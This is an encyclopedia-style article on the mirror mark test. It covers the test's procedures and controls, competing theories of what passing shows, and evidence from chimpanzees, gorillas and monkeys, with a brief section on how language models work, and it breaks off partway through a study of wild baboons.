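# Mirror self-recognition and behavioural tests of self-awareness in animals and machines

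## The mark test and the terms it is argued in

The mark test is an experiment on how animals and young children respond to their own reflections. An experimenter puts a mark where the subject can see it only in a mirror, provides one, and watches. The subject passes if it examines the mark on its own body or tries to remove it. Gordon Gallup, an American psychologist, introduced the test in 1970 with chimpanzees, and researchers have since adapted it for other primates, whales, birds, horses, fish, robots and AI models.

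A subject passes the mark test when it uses a mirror to find a mark on its own body. Gallup reads a pass as a sign of self-awareness, and according to *The Self Course* many psychology textbooks repeat his reading uncritically. Diana Reiss, a psychologist who has run mirror tests on dolphins, holds in Quanta Magazine's *A ‘Self-Aware’ Fish Raises Doubts About a Cognitive Test* that a pass shows only "one aspect of self-awareness". Morin (2010) argues in *Self-recognition, theory-of-mind, and self-awareness* that a subject probably needs only knowledge of its own body to pass. What a pass shows is therefore an open question, and the answer depends partly on what the experimenters did and partly on what people mean by terms such as "self-awareness".

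### The procedure

In a careful study, experimenters record how often the animal scratches, preens or rubs itself before it has seen the mirror, because an animal that often touches its head will eventually touch a mark there by accident. According to *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, a study of zebra finches and house crows, earlier experimenters took this baseline for elephants and dolphins, but two teams working with magpies did not.

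Next, the subject gets time to learn what a mirror does. Gallup, in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977), describes keeping each chimpanzee in a small cage in an otherwise empty room, facing a full-length mirror, for ten days. The finches and crows had eight sessions. To check that this learning was necessary, Gallup also marked several chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. If they had reached for the marks at once, the ten days of exposure would not have explained the behaviour.

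During the exposure period observers look for four kinds of behaviour, which tend to come in order. Most animals begin with a social response, threatening the reflection, calling to it or attacking it. Gallup explains that this is reasonable because the animal has never seen the face in the mirror before. Some then look behind the mirror, as if for the other animal. Next comes contingency testing, in which the subject makes unusual movements in front of the mirror, apparently to see whether the image moves too. *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* counted a fish as doing this when it leaned towards the glass, lined itself up vertically with it, or gazed at the image while swimming rapidly away. The last is self-inspection, in which the subject uses the mirror to look at itself. A chimpanzee might groom a part of its body that it cannot see directly, or pick food from between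 its teeth.

Research teams divide the sequence of responses to a mirror differently. The horse study *If horses had toes* classes looking behind the mirror as a form of contingency behaviour, while *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* has three stages, none of which includes searching behind the mirror. The differences matter most in the last stage. The cleaner fish experimenters count watching the reflection from within five centimetres as self-directed behaviour. This is much weaker evidence than a chimpanzee picking its teeth, since a fish might hover near a mirror for other reasons.

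Many experimenters use the stages to decide which subjects to mark. The horse team began marking once contingency behaviour had replaced social reactions. In *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, only the two whales that had shown both contingency testing and self-directed behaviour went on to the mark test. This selection saves effort, but the pass rate among marked animals can be much higher than the rate for the whole group.

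The subject must not notice being marked. Gallup anaesthetised each chimpanzee, took the mirror away, and painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the top half of the opposite ear with bright red dye. He reasoned that an unconscious animal could not know it had been painted, that the dye had no smell or feel, which he had checked on his own skin some days earlier, and that the animal could not see either spot without a mirror. With children, a little distraction is enough. *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life* (Rochat, 2003) describes slipping a yellow sticky note onto a child's forehead and then playing with the child to confirm that it has not noticed.

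When an awake subject can feel the marking, experimenters add a sham mark, which is invisible or transparent but applied in the same way as the real one. The sham rules out touch, smell and handling as the cause of the reaction. The horse team put an invisible mark on both cheeks before using a visible one in the same place. The beluga trainers drew on the whales during feeding, and ran sham sessions before and after the first real mark. An early sham shows whether the sensation of being drawn on is enough to send a whale to the mirror. A late one also shows whether a whale that has already found a real mark looks again whenever someone touches it.

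The remaining standard control is a mirror-absent condition. The experimenters cover the mirror or replace it with something non-reflective, then count the same behaviour again. If the subject still goes for the mark, it has found it by feel or by a direct glimpse. *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)* combines the two controls. The experimenters gave each bird either a bright mark on its black throat feathers or a black mark that was practically invisible, and placed it in front of either a mirror or a non-reflective plate of the same size. Of the four combinations, only the bright mark with the mirror lets the bird see a coloured spot in its reflection. If activity around the throat rises only in that combination, neither the feel of the mark nor general excitement at mirrors can be the reason.

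The mark test needs a non-reflective control because an animal may find the mark without using the mirror. In *Mirror-Mark Tests Performed on Jackdaws Reveal Potential Methodological Problems*, the experimenters used cardboard in place of the mirror as a control. If a jackdaw pecks at its coloured sticker while facing cardboard, it did not need a reflection to find it, so the same peck in front of a mirror is not evidence of recognition.

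The order of the conditions can also confound the test. Heyes (1995), a psychologist critical of the test, describes its core as a comparison of how often the animal touches the marked areas without a mirror and then with one. If the mirror always comes second, a difference in touching could be due to something else that changes over time, such as recovery from the anaesthetic. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito reply in *The Mirror Test* that most researchers wait for full recovery, sometimes for more than a day.

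Another control is for animals that fail the test. Experimenters put a mark where the animal can see it without a mirror, on the wrist or the belly. If the animal inspects a mark on its wrist but ignores one on its brow, it is not simply indifferent to marks.

### What counts as a pass

For an animal with hands, the score is usually a count of touches to the marked area. Gallup counted them before and after he brought the mirror back. Later experimenters also compared the marked eyebrow and ear with the unmarked ones on the other side, to avoid passing an animal that was just touching its face more. Animals without hands need other measures. The horse team counted scratching and rubbing of the face, and recorded the same behaviour on the rest of the body to check for general itchiness. A beluga cannot reach its own head, so the beluga team scored a pass when the whale turned the marked area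 towards the mirror. This is a weaker sign than touching, because the whale does nothing to the mark itself.

The threshold for passing also varies. *Mirror stimulation in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)* gives the usual rule, that the animal must touch the real mark significantly more than a sham mark, and more often with the mirror than without it. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, set a stricter rule, requiring that the subject go for the mark only when a mirror is present. A bird that occasionally touched a real mark without a mirror could pass under the first rule and fail under the second. Small samples make the threshold matter more. Each magpie had only two trials in each of the four combinations, so chance could easily affect any one bird's result.

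### Self-recognition and self-awareness

Mirror self-recognition means that a subject treats its reflection as an image of itself, and the evidence for it is behaviour. Self-awareness is a stronger claim, that the subject is aware of itself *as* itself. A man who glimpses an untidy figure on a shop's security screen may think "he needs a haircut" without realising that the figure is him. He is attending to himself but lacks the thought "that's me". *Mirror self‐recognition and self‐identification* calls the capacity for such thoughts "objective self-awareness" and distinguishes it from awareness of one's body and of one's mind.

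Psychologists commonly define self-awareness as the capacity to become the object of one's own attention. Morin uses this wording in *Self-Awareness Part 1*, and Gallup's is almost the same. Taken literally, this definition is too broad. As Gallup and colleagues observe, any animal looking into a mirror is literally the object of its own attention, yet most respond as if they had met another animal. The definition works only if the subject also knows that it is attending to itself, and researchers dispute whether passing the mark test shows this. In *Toward a Glossary of Self-related Terms*, Morin (2017) gives self-recognition and self-awareness separate entries and calls the meaning of self-recognition "particularly contentious".

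Much of the argument uses a distinction that Morin borrowed from earlier work on human personality. Public self-awareness is attention to what others could observe about oneself, such as one's body, appearance and behaviour. Private self-awareness is attention to one's inner states, such as emotions, thoughts, goals and sensations. A speaker is publicly self-aware when he notices a stain on his shirt and privately self-aware when he notices that he is nervous. Meta self-awareness is awareness that one is self-aware, as when the speaker realises that he has spent ten minutes dwelling on his nerves. Rochat instead uses "meta" for awareness of how one appears in the minds of others.

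Researchers order these kinds of self-awareness differently. Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024), in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, treat public self-awareness as the basic level and private self-awareness as a more sophisticated one. Morin puts both on the same level of his four-level scheme of consciousness, with meta self-awareness above them. Some cases are also hard to classify. Kohda and colleagues count a remembered image of one's own face as private because nobody else can observe it, although others can see the face itself.

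The ecological self is more basic than all of these. Psychologists use the term, which goes back to James Gibson's work on perception, for the sense of where one's body is and how it is moving that comes with perceiving and acting. A person uses it when ducking under a low beam. Kohda and colleagues suggest that if the ecological self counts as public self-awareness, then public self-awareness is very old and extends to roundworms, insects and molluscs. This is hard to reconcile with Morin's definition, which requires attention directed at the self, because a person can duck under a beam while thinking about something else. Morin also allows that an organism can have a self without knowing about it. Without the attention requirement, nearly every moving animal would count as self-aware and the mark test would be unnecessary.

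### False positives, false negatives and shortcuts

A false positive is a pass by a subject that lacks the capacity. A toddler who wipes a runny nose in front of a mirror, and happens to wipe off a spot of rouge, passes without recognising themselves. A false negative is a failure by a subject that has the capacity. Rochat mentions a case most adults know, being frightened by a stranger who turns out to be their own reflection. Blind people also fail the test because they cannot see the reflection, although they are self-aware.

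A shortcut is any way of passing a test without using the capacity the test is meant to detect. Gallup and colleagues compare animals trained to touch marks with a pupil who scores well on an IQ test by memorising the answers. Shortcuts often produce false positives, but not always. The pupil may also be clever, in which case the high score is correct but provides no evidence of intelligence.

The sham mark and the mirror-absent condition rule out passes that depend on touch, smell or habit, but they do not prevent false negatives. Kobayashi and colleagues call the test unreliable for animals with no interest in a meaningless mark and no motive to remove it, which is why a failure is usually weaker evidence than a pass. With machines, the concern is false positives, because an engineer can build a system to produce whatever behaviour counts as passing.

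### What language models do

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that developers tune on huge amounts of text. Given some text, called the prompt, it computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer version. Repeating this produces replies of any length. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to act as an assistant. The model's input includes the words it has already produced, in the same form as words that a person typed.

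As a neural network processes an input, it computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, which researchers can record and alter. A vision-language model takes images as well as text, using an additional component to convert each picture into numbers that the rest of the network can process together with words. Unless engineers connect the model to a real or simulated body, it has no movements of its own to compare with those in the picture. However, its training text very probably contained descriptions of the mark test, including what a subject must do to pass.

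## What a pass is supposed to require

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what a subject needs to pass the mark test. Some think it needs a concept of itself, and others think a sense of its own body is enough. Any answer has to explain why monkeys can learn to use mirrors well and still fail. In the 1980s Shoji Itakura trained Japanese macaques to guide their hands by a reflection, for example to pick a box containing food or press lit keys in the right order, but they continued to fail tests of self-recognition. The philosopher Alexandria Boyle, in *Mirror self‐recognition and self‐identification*, concludes that a pass requires more than knowing how mirrors work.

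### Gallup's self-concept

In 1970 Gallup wrote that recognising one's reflection seems to require "a rather advanced form of intellect". He presented his chimpanzees, in a passage that Quanta Magazine quotes, as the first experimental evidence of a self-concept in an animal other than a human. The argument he developed over the following decades has four premises:

1. An animal that uses a mirror to find a mark on its own face must take the animal in the mirror to be itself.
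2. It can do so only if it has a sense of identity, which it acquires by living among others and finding that it is both like them and distinct from them.
3. Identity is one part of a self-concept, which also includes a sense of continuing over time and a sense of being the agent of one's own actions.
4. An animal with a self-concept can use its own experience as a model of what others experience.

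Gallup concludes that an animal that passes can also attribute mental states to others, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. As Kohda and colleagues describe his account, each part of the self-concept brings a further ability: continuity lets an animal think about its past and future, agency gives it theory of mind, and identity lets it reflect on death. He holds that a species either has self-awareness or lacks it.

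To support the second premise, Gallup cites a 1971 study in which chimpanzees reared in isolation failed the test while chimpanzees born in the wild passed. This support is weak because isolation harms a young ape in many ways, any of which might affect how it behaves in front of a mirror.

The first premise is nearly a truism, and Boyle accepts it. She objects to the third and fourth. A mirror shows a body, and nothing in the task draws the animal's attention to its own mind. The animal probably uses mental capacities to compare what it sees with what it feels, but using a capacity does not require thinking about it. Even if the animal did think about one of these capacities, it would still be far from understanding other minds. To work out from its own case what a rival wants, it would need to know what causes a given mental state in itself and what that state makes it do.

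Heyes raised a different difficulty in 1995. In one large study, chimpanzees' self-directed behaviour in front of mirrors rose between the ages of one and fifteen and then fell sharply in mature adults. If this behaviour indicates a self-concept, chimpanzees acquire one as they grow up and then lose it. Gallup could answer that adults lose interest in mirrors, but then the behaviour is a poor measure of which animals have a self-concept.

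### Theories that require only knowledge of the body

Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, doubted that apes use mirrors to inspect their bodies, partly because of the anaesthetic, but argued that even if they did, this would not show that they have a self-concept. To learn about its body from a mirror, an animal must be able to tell sensations that come from its own body from those that come from elsewhere. Otherwise it could not learn that what it sees in the mirror goes with what it feels. Heyes loosely calls this ability a "body concept". An animal needs the same ability to move around without bumping into things, so inspecting its body in a mirror is no better evidence of a self-concept than avoiding obstacles is.

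Mitchell and Anderson (1998), in *Primate theory of mind is a Turing test*, reply that on this reasoning every sighted animal should pass. They add that human infants can distinguish their own bodily sensations from outside ones by five months but show no sign of recognising themselves until 10 to 19 months later.

The reply does not quite refute Heyes. She claims that passing requires a body concept and implies nothing mental beyond it, and an animal could have that concept without ever learning to use it at a mirror. Still, her account doesn't explain why Itakura's macaques failed. They distinguished their own hands from other things and learned to guide them by a reflection, which is about all she requires.

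Kinaesthesia is the ability to sense the position and movement of one's body without looking. Kinaesthetic-visual matching means detecting that a movement one sees corresponds to a movement one feels oneself making. Robert Mitchell, the first of the two psychologists who replied to Heyes, thinks a pass requires a richer ability, in which the subject uses felt movement to form a visual image of its own body. This image may be little more than a moving outline, without colour or fur.

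A subject with this image needs only to know that reflections are accurate images of objects and move when the objects do. It then notices that the figure in the mirror has the same outline as its own body and moves at the same time, and infers that the figure is an image of its body. It never has to think about its own mind. In *Kinesthetic-visual matching and the self-concept as explanations of mirror-self-recognition* (1997), Mitchell traces the idea to Guillaume, an earlier psychologist, and calls Gallup's model conceptually incoherent.

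Infants show that noticing the match is not enough to pass the mark test. In *Detection of intermodal proprioceptive visual contingency*, Bahrick and Watson (1985) showed babies a live video of their own body alongside a video that did not match their movements. Five-month-olds told the two apart even when they could not see their bodies directly, but three-month-olds did not do so reliably. Most children do not pass the mark test until their second year. Mitchell can explain the delay by saying that the babies do not yet understand mirrors, or that they detect the match without forming an image of their own outline.

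Monkeys are a harder case for Mitchell. They can see their own arms and bellies, and they know that mirrors show other things accurately. Boyle asks why a monkey cannot use this to infer that it is the one in the mirror. Mitchell needs to explain what the image formed from felt movement provides that sight does not. If it provides nothing more, lacking it cannot be the whole reason that monkeys fail.

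Josef Perner, and later Thomas Suddendorf and David Butler, base their accounts on the subject's expectation of how it looks. Perner distinguishes primary representations, which track how things are now, from secondary representations, which can stand for past, future or imagined situations. He argues that to understand a mirror, a child must be able to compare a model of itself in reality with a model of itself in the mirror. Suddendorf and Butler add that the first model can come from having seen oneself. The mark test seems to depend on such an expectation, since a subject has no reason to investigate a red spot unless it expected to see itself without one.

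Nielsen, Suddendorf and Slaughter (2006) found that young children did worse at recognising themselves when their clothes had been secretly changed before the mark was applied, and much better once they had been able to see what they were wearing. An outline formed from felt movement would contain no information about clothes, so the result favours the view that children use a remembered appearance over the view that they only match felt movement to the image. Mitchell has disputed the study.

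The theory does not easily explain why self-recognition should be special. Suddendorf and Butler hold that all great apes can compare several representations of one thing, although not every ape applies this ability to its reflection. But monkeys also seem to compare representations when they see food in a mirror and reach for the real food. They must also have some visual knowledge of their own bodies, so it is unclear what stops them from comparing that knowledge with their reflection.

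### Degrees and kinds of self-awareness

The primatologist Frans de Waal disputed the assumption that self-awareness is either present or absent. De Waal and colleagues (2005) describe the mark test as a "lightning rod" for people who reject sharp cognitive boundaries between species. The same year, the team found that capuchin monkeys make more eye contact with their reflections than with an unfamiliar monkey behind a transparent screen. The capuchins did not seem to recognise themselves, but they treated the reflection differently from a stranger.

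In 2019 de Waal set out his gradualist view that self-awareness comes in steps. Kohda and colleagues list the observations behind it: species other than great apes pass the mirror test, some animals pass when they can feel the mark as well as see it, some use mirrors to find food, and some that fail treat the reflection as a strange kind of companion. The gradualist view requires the extra premise that all these behaviours measure the same thing. A capuchin that finds its reflection peculiar might be slightly self-aware, or it might only have noticed that the monkey in the mirror copies everything it does.

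The gradualist view easily explains the macaques as animals partway along the scale, but it is hard to refute, because almost any behaviour fits somewhere on that scale. It would be easier to test if the steps came in a fixed order. For example, no species would then pass the mark test without being able to use a mirror to find food. Kohda and colleagues also object that nobody has given an ecological reason why a few species have reached the top step while many others, some closely related, have not.

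Morin distinguishes public from private self-awareness. He argues that passing the mirror test most probably requires only kinaesthetic-visual matching. The subject matches movements that others can see, so in his terms a pass shows public self-awareness but does not settle whether the subject has private self-awareness. He also criticises researchers who locate self-awareness in the right half of the brain because mirror and theory-of-mind tasks seem to increase activity there. Their argument works only if those tasks measure self-awareness.

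According to Kohda and colleagues, Morin also holds that private self-awareness requires speech. If it does, no animal without language could have it, whatever the animal did in front of a mirror. One can accept his reading of the mark test without accepting this claim.

### From "that's me" to a concept of oneself

Boyle explains the monkeys' behaviour by proposing that they cannot think "that's me". A woman who sees an arm move on a live video of a crowd can wonder whose arm it is and get the answer wrong, but if she feels her arm move, she cannot sensibly wonder whose it is. Philosophers say the judgement based on feeling is immune to error through misidentification. Boyle thinks most animals have thoughts of this kind, such as that they are hungry or in pain, and calls the capacity for them subjective self-awareness.

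Someone who thinks "that's me" can be wrong about who "that" is. Boyle's example is Winnie-the-Pooh, who follows a trail of footprints around a thicket until Christopher Robin points out that Pooh made them himself. The footprints don't look like Pooh, so he has to connect "whoever left these tracks" with "me", and he could have been wrong. She argues that this is difficult for an animal because its ordinary sense of itself does not include any description. It feels its hunger and its movements without picturing the thing that has them, so this sense of itself doesn't prepare it to find that thing among the objects it can see. Matching a reflected banana to a real one is easier for a monkey because it only has to compare two objects it can see.

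This would explain why monkeys can use mirrors but fail the test. So far, though, the main evidence that monkeys lack the thought is that they fail. Independent evidence would have to come from situations like Pooh's, where an animal could work out that something was its own doing without seeing its own image.

A pass shows at most that the animal uses the image as information about its own body. To conclude that the animal thinks "that's me", one must assume that it has no simpler way to find the mark. It might, for instance, have learned that when the image shows a spot in a certain place, it will find something by touching its own body there. Boyle also mentions an animal that thinks "that guy's marked, maybe I am too?" and checks. In *Mental vs. Embodied Models of Mirrored Self-Recognition* (2008), John Schwenkler questions the common assumption that self-recognition is an inference from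 existing self-awareness, and sketches an "embodied" alternative.

Even if an animal looking in a mirror thinks "that's me", concluding that it has a concept of itself takes another premise. On one influential account, having a concept means being able to combine it freely with others. A creature with the concepts "bone", "tree" and "under" can think both that the bone is under the tree and that the tree is under the bone. Many philosophers add that it must be able to think these things when neither object is in view. By that standard, an animal with a self-concept could think about itself away from the mirror, for example about where it will be tomorrow. The mark test examines the animal only in front of a mirror, so Boyle describes self-recognition as a step towards a self-concept and declines to call it evidence of one.

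In two papers from 2012 and 2013, Stephane Savanah tried to supply the missing premise by arguing that an animal that passes treats its reflection as a symbol, and that understanding symbols requires concepts. Since concepts depend on one another, he thought, an animal with any concepts would eventually have a concept of itself as an agent. Boyle replies that Savanah uses "ascribing meaning" in two senses. Treating a painting as standing for a ship is different from classifying it as a painting, and an animal might do the first without the second. It might also have a few concepts without having all the others. Mitchell (2015) objects that Savanah misdescribes the matching theory.

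A concept of one's body and its place in the world would still not be a concept of one's own mind. Gallup's conclusion about other minds requires the animal to represent its own mental states and their causes, and a pass gives no direct evidence that it does. Kohda and colleagues reverse his inference: they think evidence of theory of mind in a species would show that it has private self-awareness, but not vice versa.

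### Where the theories differ

The theories make different predictions about experiments other than the standard mark test. Where a theorist made no explicit prediction, the table gives what the theory's premises imply.

| Theory | Photograph of oneself | Delayed video of oneself | Training | Species that fail | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup's self-concept | Recognises it | Recognises it, because a self-concept includes continuity over time | Can produce the behaviour without the capacity | Lack a self-concept | Theory of mind, thinking about past and future, awareness of death |
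| Mitchell's matching | Fails, unless it has already learned how it looks | Does worse, because felt and seen movement no longer match | Produces a real pass if it teaches the match | Lack matching, even if they understand mirrors | Possibly pretence and planned deception; theory of mind need not follow |
| Heyes's body concept | Fails, unless it has learned the association | Does worse, because the image no longer goes with bodily sensation | An ordinary way to learn to pass | Have not learned to use the image; may still have a body concept | Moving around without collisions |
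| Perner, and Suddendorf and Butler on expected appearance | Recognises it if the expectation is up to date | Recognises it on the same condition | Helps if the subject learns how it looks | Cannot compare two representations of themselves | Representing past, future and imagined situations |
| De Waal's degrees | Some species manage mirrors but not photographs | Some species manage live images but not delayed ones | May move an animal further along | Have less self-awareness, which other mirror behaviour may reveal | Vary by degree |
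| Morin's public self-awareness | Fails if it relies on matching | Does worse if it relies on matching | A trained pass shows no more than an untrained one | Nothing follows about private self-awareness | None follows; private self-awareness requires speech |
| Boyle's "that's me" | Recognises it | Recognises it | Might develop the thought | May lack the thought despite skill with mirrors | A step towards planning and theory of mind, without guaranteeing either |

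A photograph does not move, so a subject that recognises itself in one cannot be matching movements at that moment. Kohda and colleagues make this argument about cleaner wrasse, which they report respond to photographs of themselves. But the subject might have learned its own face earlier, by matching movements in a mirror, and then remembered it. Recognising a photograph would then show that the subject has a stored image of itself, as Suddendorf and Butler expect, but would not rule out a role for matching.

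A mirror image always matches the subject in both timing and appearance, while delayed video removes the match in timing and leaves the appearance almost unchanged. The University of Queensland's *The nature of self-recognition* describes a project that used digital video to vary the timing and appearance of the image for children aged two to four, including autistic children. A child who relies on movement should have trouble with a delay, and a child who relies on a remembered appearance should have trouble with an altered picture.

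Gallup's strongest claim is in the last column, where he expects species that pass to understand other minds as well. Heyes proposed a test for this, later known as the goggles test. *Great apes use self experience to anticipate* (Kano et al., 2019) explains that the subject first tries on unfamiliar goggles and finds out whether it can see through them. Researchers then check whether it uses that experience to judge what someone else wearing the goggles can see. It cannot rely on how people in goggles usually behave, because it has never seen anyone wear them.

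Heyes also cites autistic children, who reportedly begin to use mirrors to inspect their bodies at the usual age although they seem unable to attribute beliefs to others. Mitchell and Anderson find the claim about age surprising, because the youngest autistic children tested were already three. But their objection is only about age, which matters less than whether these children pass at all. If children who cannot attribute beliefs still pass, then passing does not require theory of mind, and Gallup would have to explain why having a self-concept did not give them that ability.

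## Chimpanzees, monkeys and human children

These theories are all attempts to explain a difference between apes and monkeys that Gallup reported in 1970. *Simian Selves* (Shmuely, 2026), a history of how the mirror test came to matter in animal law, describes Gallup's subjects as four wild-born chimpanzees at the Delta Regional Primate Research Center. Each spent two days alone in a small cage before Gallup put a mirror in front of it.

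The chimpanzees' social responses soon faded. Gallup reports that after the second or third day they began to use the mirror to inspect themselves, and they also made faces at it and blew bubbles. They spent less time looking at it than before.

After the ten days of exposure to the mirror and the marking under anaesthetic, the chimpanzees touched the dyed spots more than 25 times as often when the mirror was returned as they had without it. They reached for the brow over twice as often as for the ear, and they again spent much longer looking at the mirror. Some looked at or smelled the fingers that had touched the spots, although the dye had dried and did not come off. An animal that had brushed its brow by accident would have no reason to do this.

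The marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror treated their reflection as another chimpanzee and ignored the dye, so the dye probably didn't itch. Their behaviour is weaker evidence that the others had learned to recognise themselves, because a chimpanzee busy reacting to its reflection as a stranger has little reason to touch its own brow.

Wild-born rhesus, stumptail and cynomolgus macaques went through the same procedure, with up to 21 days of mirror exposure. None used the mirror to inspect its own body, and none reached for the dye.

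### Did the anaesthetic cause the touching?

Gallup recalls in Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror* that his result "didn't require any statistics." Heyes disagreed, because Gallup had published only the total number of touches for the whole group, so readers could not tell whether all four chimpanzees had touched their marks or one had done most of the touching.

Her main objection, first published in 1994, was that the anaesthetic might still have been wearing off during the first period, when there was no mirror. Chimpanzees often touch their faces anyway. If the drug suppressed this habit and it returned gradually as the drug wore off, touches would rise in the second period even if the animals learned nothing from the mirror. Monkeys would fail the test because they rarely touch their faces. One team counted 6.1 face touches per five minutes in chimpanzees and 0.3 in monkeys,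 although another team counted 4.2 in monkeys.

Heyes also argued that the effect was usually small. In a 1993 study by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli and colleagues, 30 chimpanzees touched their marks an average of 2.5 times in half an hour without the mirror and 3.9 times with it. In a 1991 study of 11 chimpanzees, the average was slightly lower with the mirror.

Mitchell and Anderson replied that these averages mix animals that passed with animals that failed. In Povinelli's study, the ten chimpanzees that passed touched their marks an average of 11.2 times with the mirror and 1.6 times without it. Of the 20 that failed, 18 never touched the mark while in front of the mirror, although 12 had touched it at least once beforehand.

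The contrast among the animals that passed is partly circular, because they passed by touching the mark in front of the mirror. The animals that failed are better evidence against Heyes. At least ten of them touched their marks before the mirror was introduced and not at all afterwards. If the drug had been suppressing face-touching, they should have touched their marks more as it wore off.

Comparing the marked brow and ear with the unmarked ones is a stronger test, because a general return of face-touching should affect both sides equally. *Further Reflections on Self-Recognition in Primates*, the 1995 reply by Gallup and several co-authors, included such a comparison for one chimpanzee, Megan. Heyes answered that Megan might have touched the marked side by chance, because it itched, or because she habitually favoured that side. Someone in the room might also have unintentionally encouraged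 her. Heyes proposed filming chimpanzees with nobody present and counting touches to both sides, with and without a mirror. If the animals were using the mirror to find the marks, they would favour the marked side only when the mirror was there.

Povinelli, Gallup and colleagues (1997), in *Chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors*, made a comparison of this kind and concluded that it falsified her central predictions. According to Gallup and colleagues, the chimpanzees touched the marked brow and ear almost exclusively, and only when they could see themselves. Their interest was strongest just after the mirror appeared and then faded quickly, whereas it should have risen gradually if a drug were wearing off.

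The comparison between the marked and unmarked sides is the main reason to reject Heyes's explanation that the mirror merely excited the animals, because excitement would not direct their hands to the marked side. The timing adds little because, as Heyes had already pointed out, excitement could also cause an early burst of touching.

Marking an animal while it is awake would avoid the problem, but the early evidence from this method was thin. In 1988 two researchers restrained Barash, a two-year-old chimpanzee, and put dye on one of his ears and the solvent alone on the other. They reported positive results but gave no counts.

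### How many chimpanzees pass

Povinelli's 1993 study of 92 captive chimpanzees is also the main source on how common self-recognition is in the species. According to *Mirror self-recognition* (Anderson and Gallup, 2015), only one of the 46 chimpanzees aged two to six showed it, either by inspecting itself or by passing the mark test. The signs were most common between ages eight and 15 and then declined, which Heyes cited against Gallup's self-concept interpretation. Older adults were also less interested in their reflections.

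The mark test alone does not show this age pattern. Povinelli's team marked 38 of the chimpanzees, aged from three to 31. When Heyes reanalysed the results, she found no reliable relationship between age and passing. If anything, younger animals were more likely to touch their marks more often with the mirror than without it. The age pattern probably comes mostly from how often the chimpanzees inspected themselves, which may depend on how much mirrors interest them.

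Other studies found signs of self-recognition in chimpanzees much younger than eight. Four chimpanzees aged three to six passed in a 1971 experiment by Gallup's group. A 1992 study found the first signs at about two and a half years. A third team put the age at 24 months if any mirror-guided touch to the body counted, and 28 months if the animal had to touch the mark.

An individual's result can also change. Researchers retested 12 chimpanzees eight years after their first assessment, and 67 per cent reacted as they had before. Anderson and Gallup treat this as evidence of a stable trait, but about four of the 12 gave a different result. A chimpanzee that fails once might pass on another occasion.

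Kohda and colleagues estimate that even in species known to pass the test, only 30 to 40 per cent of individuals do, which is consistent with Povinelli's result of ten out of 30. They think it irrational to conclude that a chimpanzee that passes is self-aware and one that fails is not. Differences in curiosity or sensitivity could explain why only some animals touch the mark.

### Orangutans, bonobos and gorillas

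In 1973 Jürgen Lethmate and Gerti Dücker gave a mirror to two zoo orangutans and six chimpanzees. Individuals of both species used it to find marks and to inspect parts of their bodies they could not see directly. The gibbons and monkeys in the same study did neither. Heyes objected that the experimenters had not marked the animals secretly, so an ape could have felt where the mark went. In a 1981 study, Susan Suarez and Gallup found self-recognition in another orangutan, and Anderson and Gallup consider the ability well established in orangutans.

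Several bonobos picked at their noses and the skin around their eyes while looking in a mirror, some the first time they saw one. Anderson and Gallup describe three main studies of bonobos, none of which included a mark test. They accept the self-inspection as sufficient evidence of self-recognition, since Gallup designed the mark test to confirm what he had already seen chimpanzees do.

Most gorillas tested have failed, even though gorillas are more closely related to chimpanzees and humans than orangutans are. The gorillas that Suarez and Gallup tested in 1981 paid close attention to marks on their wrists but ignored those on their brows, even after six extra days with the mirror. Three other teams tested two gorillas each and also found no self-recognition, in one case after almost 400 hours of mirror exposure.

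The best-known exception is Koko, a gorilla raised by humans who taught her signs from American Sign Language. At 19, she almost never touched the target area on her head in sham sessions, but touched it nearly 50 times when she had a real mark and a mirror.

One explanation is that gorillas avoid looking each other in the face, so they do not look straight at their reflections either. On this account, Koko never learned to avoid faces. Kohda and colleagues regard the gorilla failures as a prime example of false negatives because of this avoidance.

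In 1999 Daniel Shillito and colleagues tested the gaze-avoidance explanation by setting two mirrors at an angle, so that a gorilla could see its face without making eye contact. Two adults had access to the mirrors for about 45 minutes a day for 33 days. Neither inspected itself or touched the mark on its head, though both showed great interest in marks on their wrists. This is evidence against gaze avoidance as the whole explanation, but a study of two animals cannot rule it out for the species.

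Povinelli proposed instead that the ancestors of gorillas could recognise themselves and that gorillas lost the ability, which Koko's unusual upbringing revived. This is harder to maintain given the case of Xebo, a male who, as Shmuely recounts, grew up with other gorillas at Barcelona Zoo. He touched his marks significantly more with a mirror than without one. In another study, a 45-year-old male called Otto touched his mark most when the mirror was present, but he never used the mirror to explore the rest of his body.

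At least eight gorillas failed in the four studies that found no self-recognition, while researchers have claimed that about six passed without special training. That pass rate is no worse than the chimpanzees' ten out of 30, but it isn't reliable, because a result from a single gorilla is much easier to publish if the animal passes. Anderson and Gallup conclude that some gorillas may be able to recognise themselves, but complain that convincing video evidence is lacking.

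### Monkeys and the wild baboons

Gallup considered that monkeys might need more time with a mirror. He gave one macaque more than 2,400 hours over five months, and it still showed no convincing sign of self-recognition. Another team gave olive baboons up to 250 hours, then tried and failed to teach one to recognise its reflection by rewarding it with raisins. Some rhesus macaques do pass the mirror test after extensive training.

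In 1995 Marc Hauser and colleagues claimed that cotton-top tamarins, small monkeys with conspicuous white tufts of hair on their heads, spontaneously passed the mirror test. They dyed the tufts and found that the tamarins looked in the mirror for longer. Gallup and colleagues answered that a tamarin would also stare at a stranger with bright purple hair. In the videos, they saw the animals scratching themselves, sometimes with a hind leg, without touching the dyed hair. Hauser's team later failed to repeat the result.

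Most of these studies used only a few captive animals. Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025), in *Wild recognition*, tested far more monkeys, and did so in the wild. They fixed mirrors about half a metre square near water points used by two troops of chacma baboons in Namibia. They marked the baboons with a laser pointer instead of dye, so they did not have to catch or anaesthetise them.

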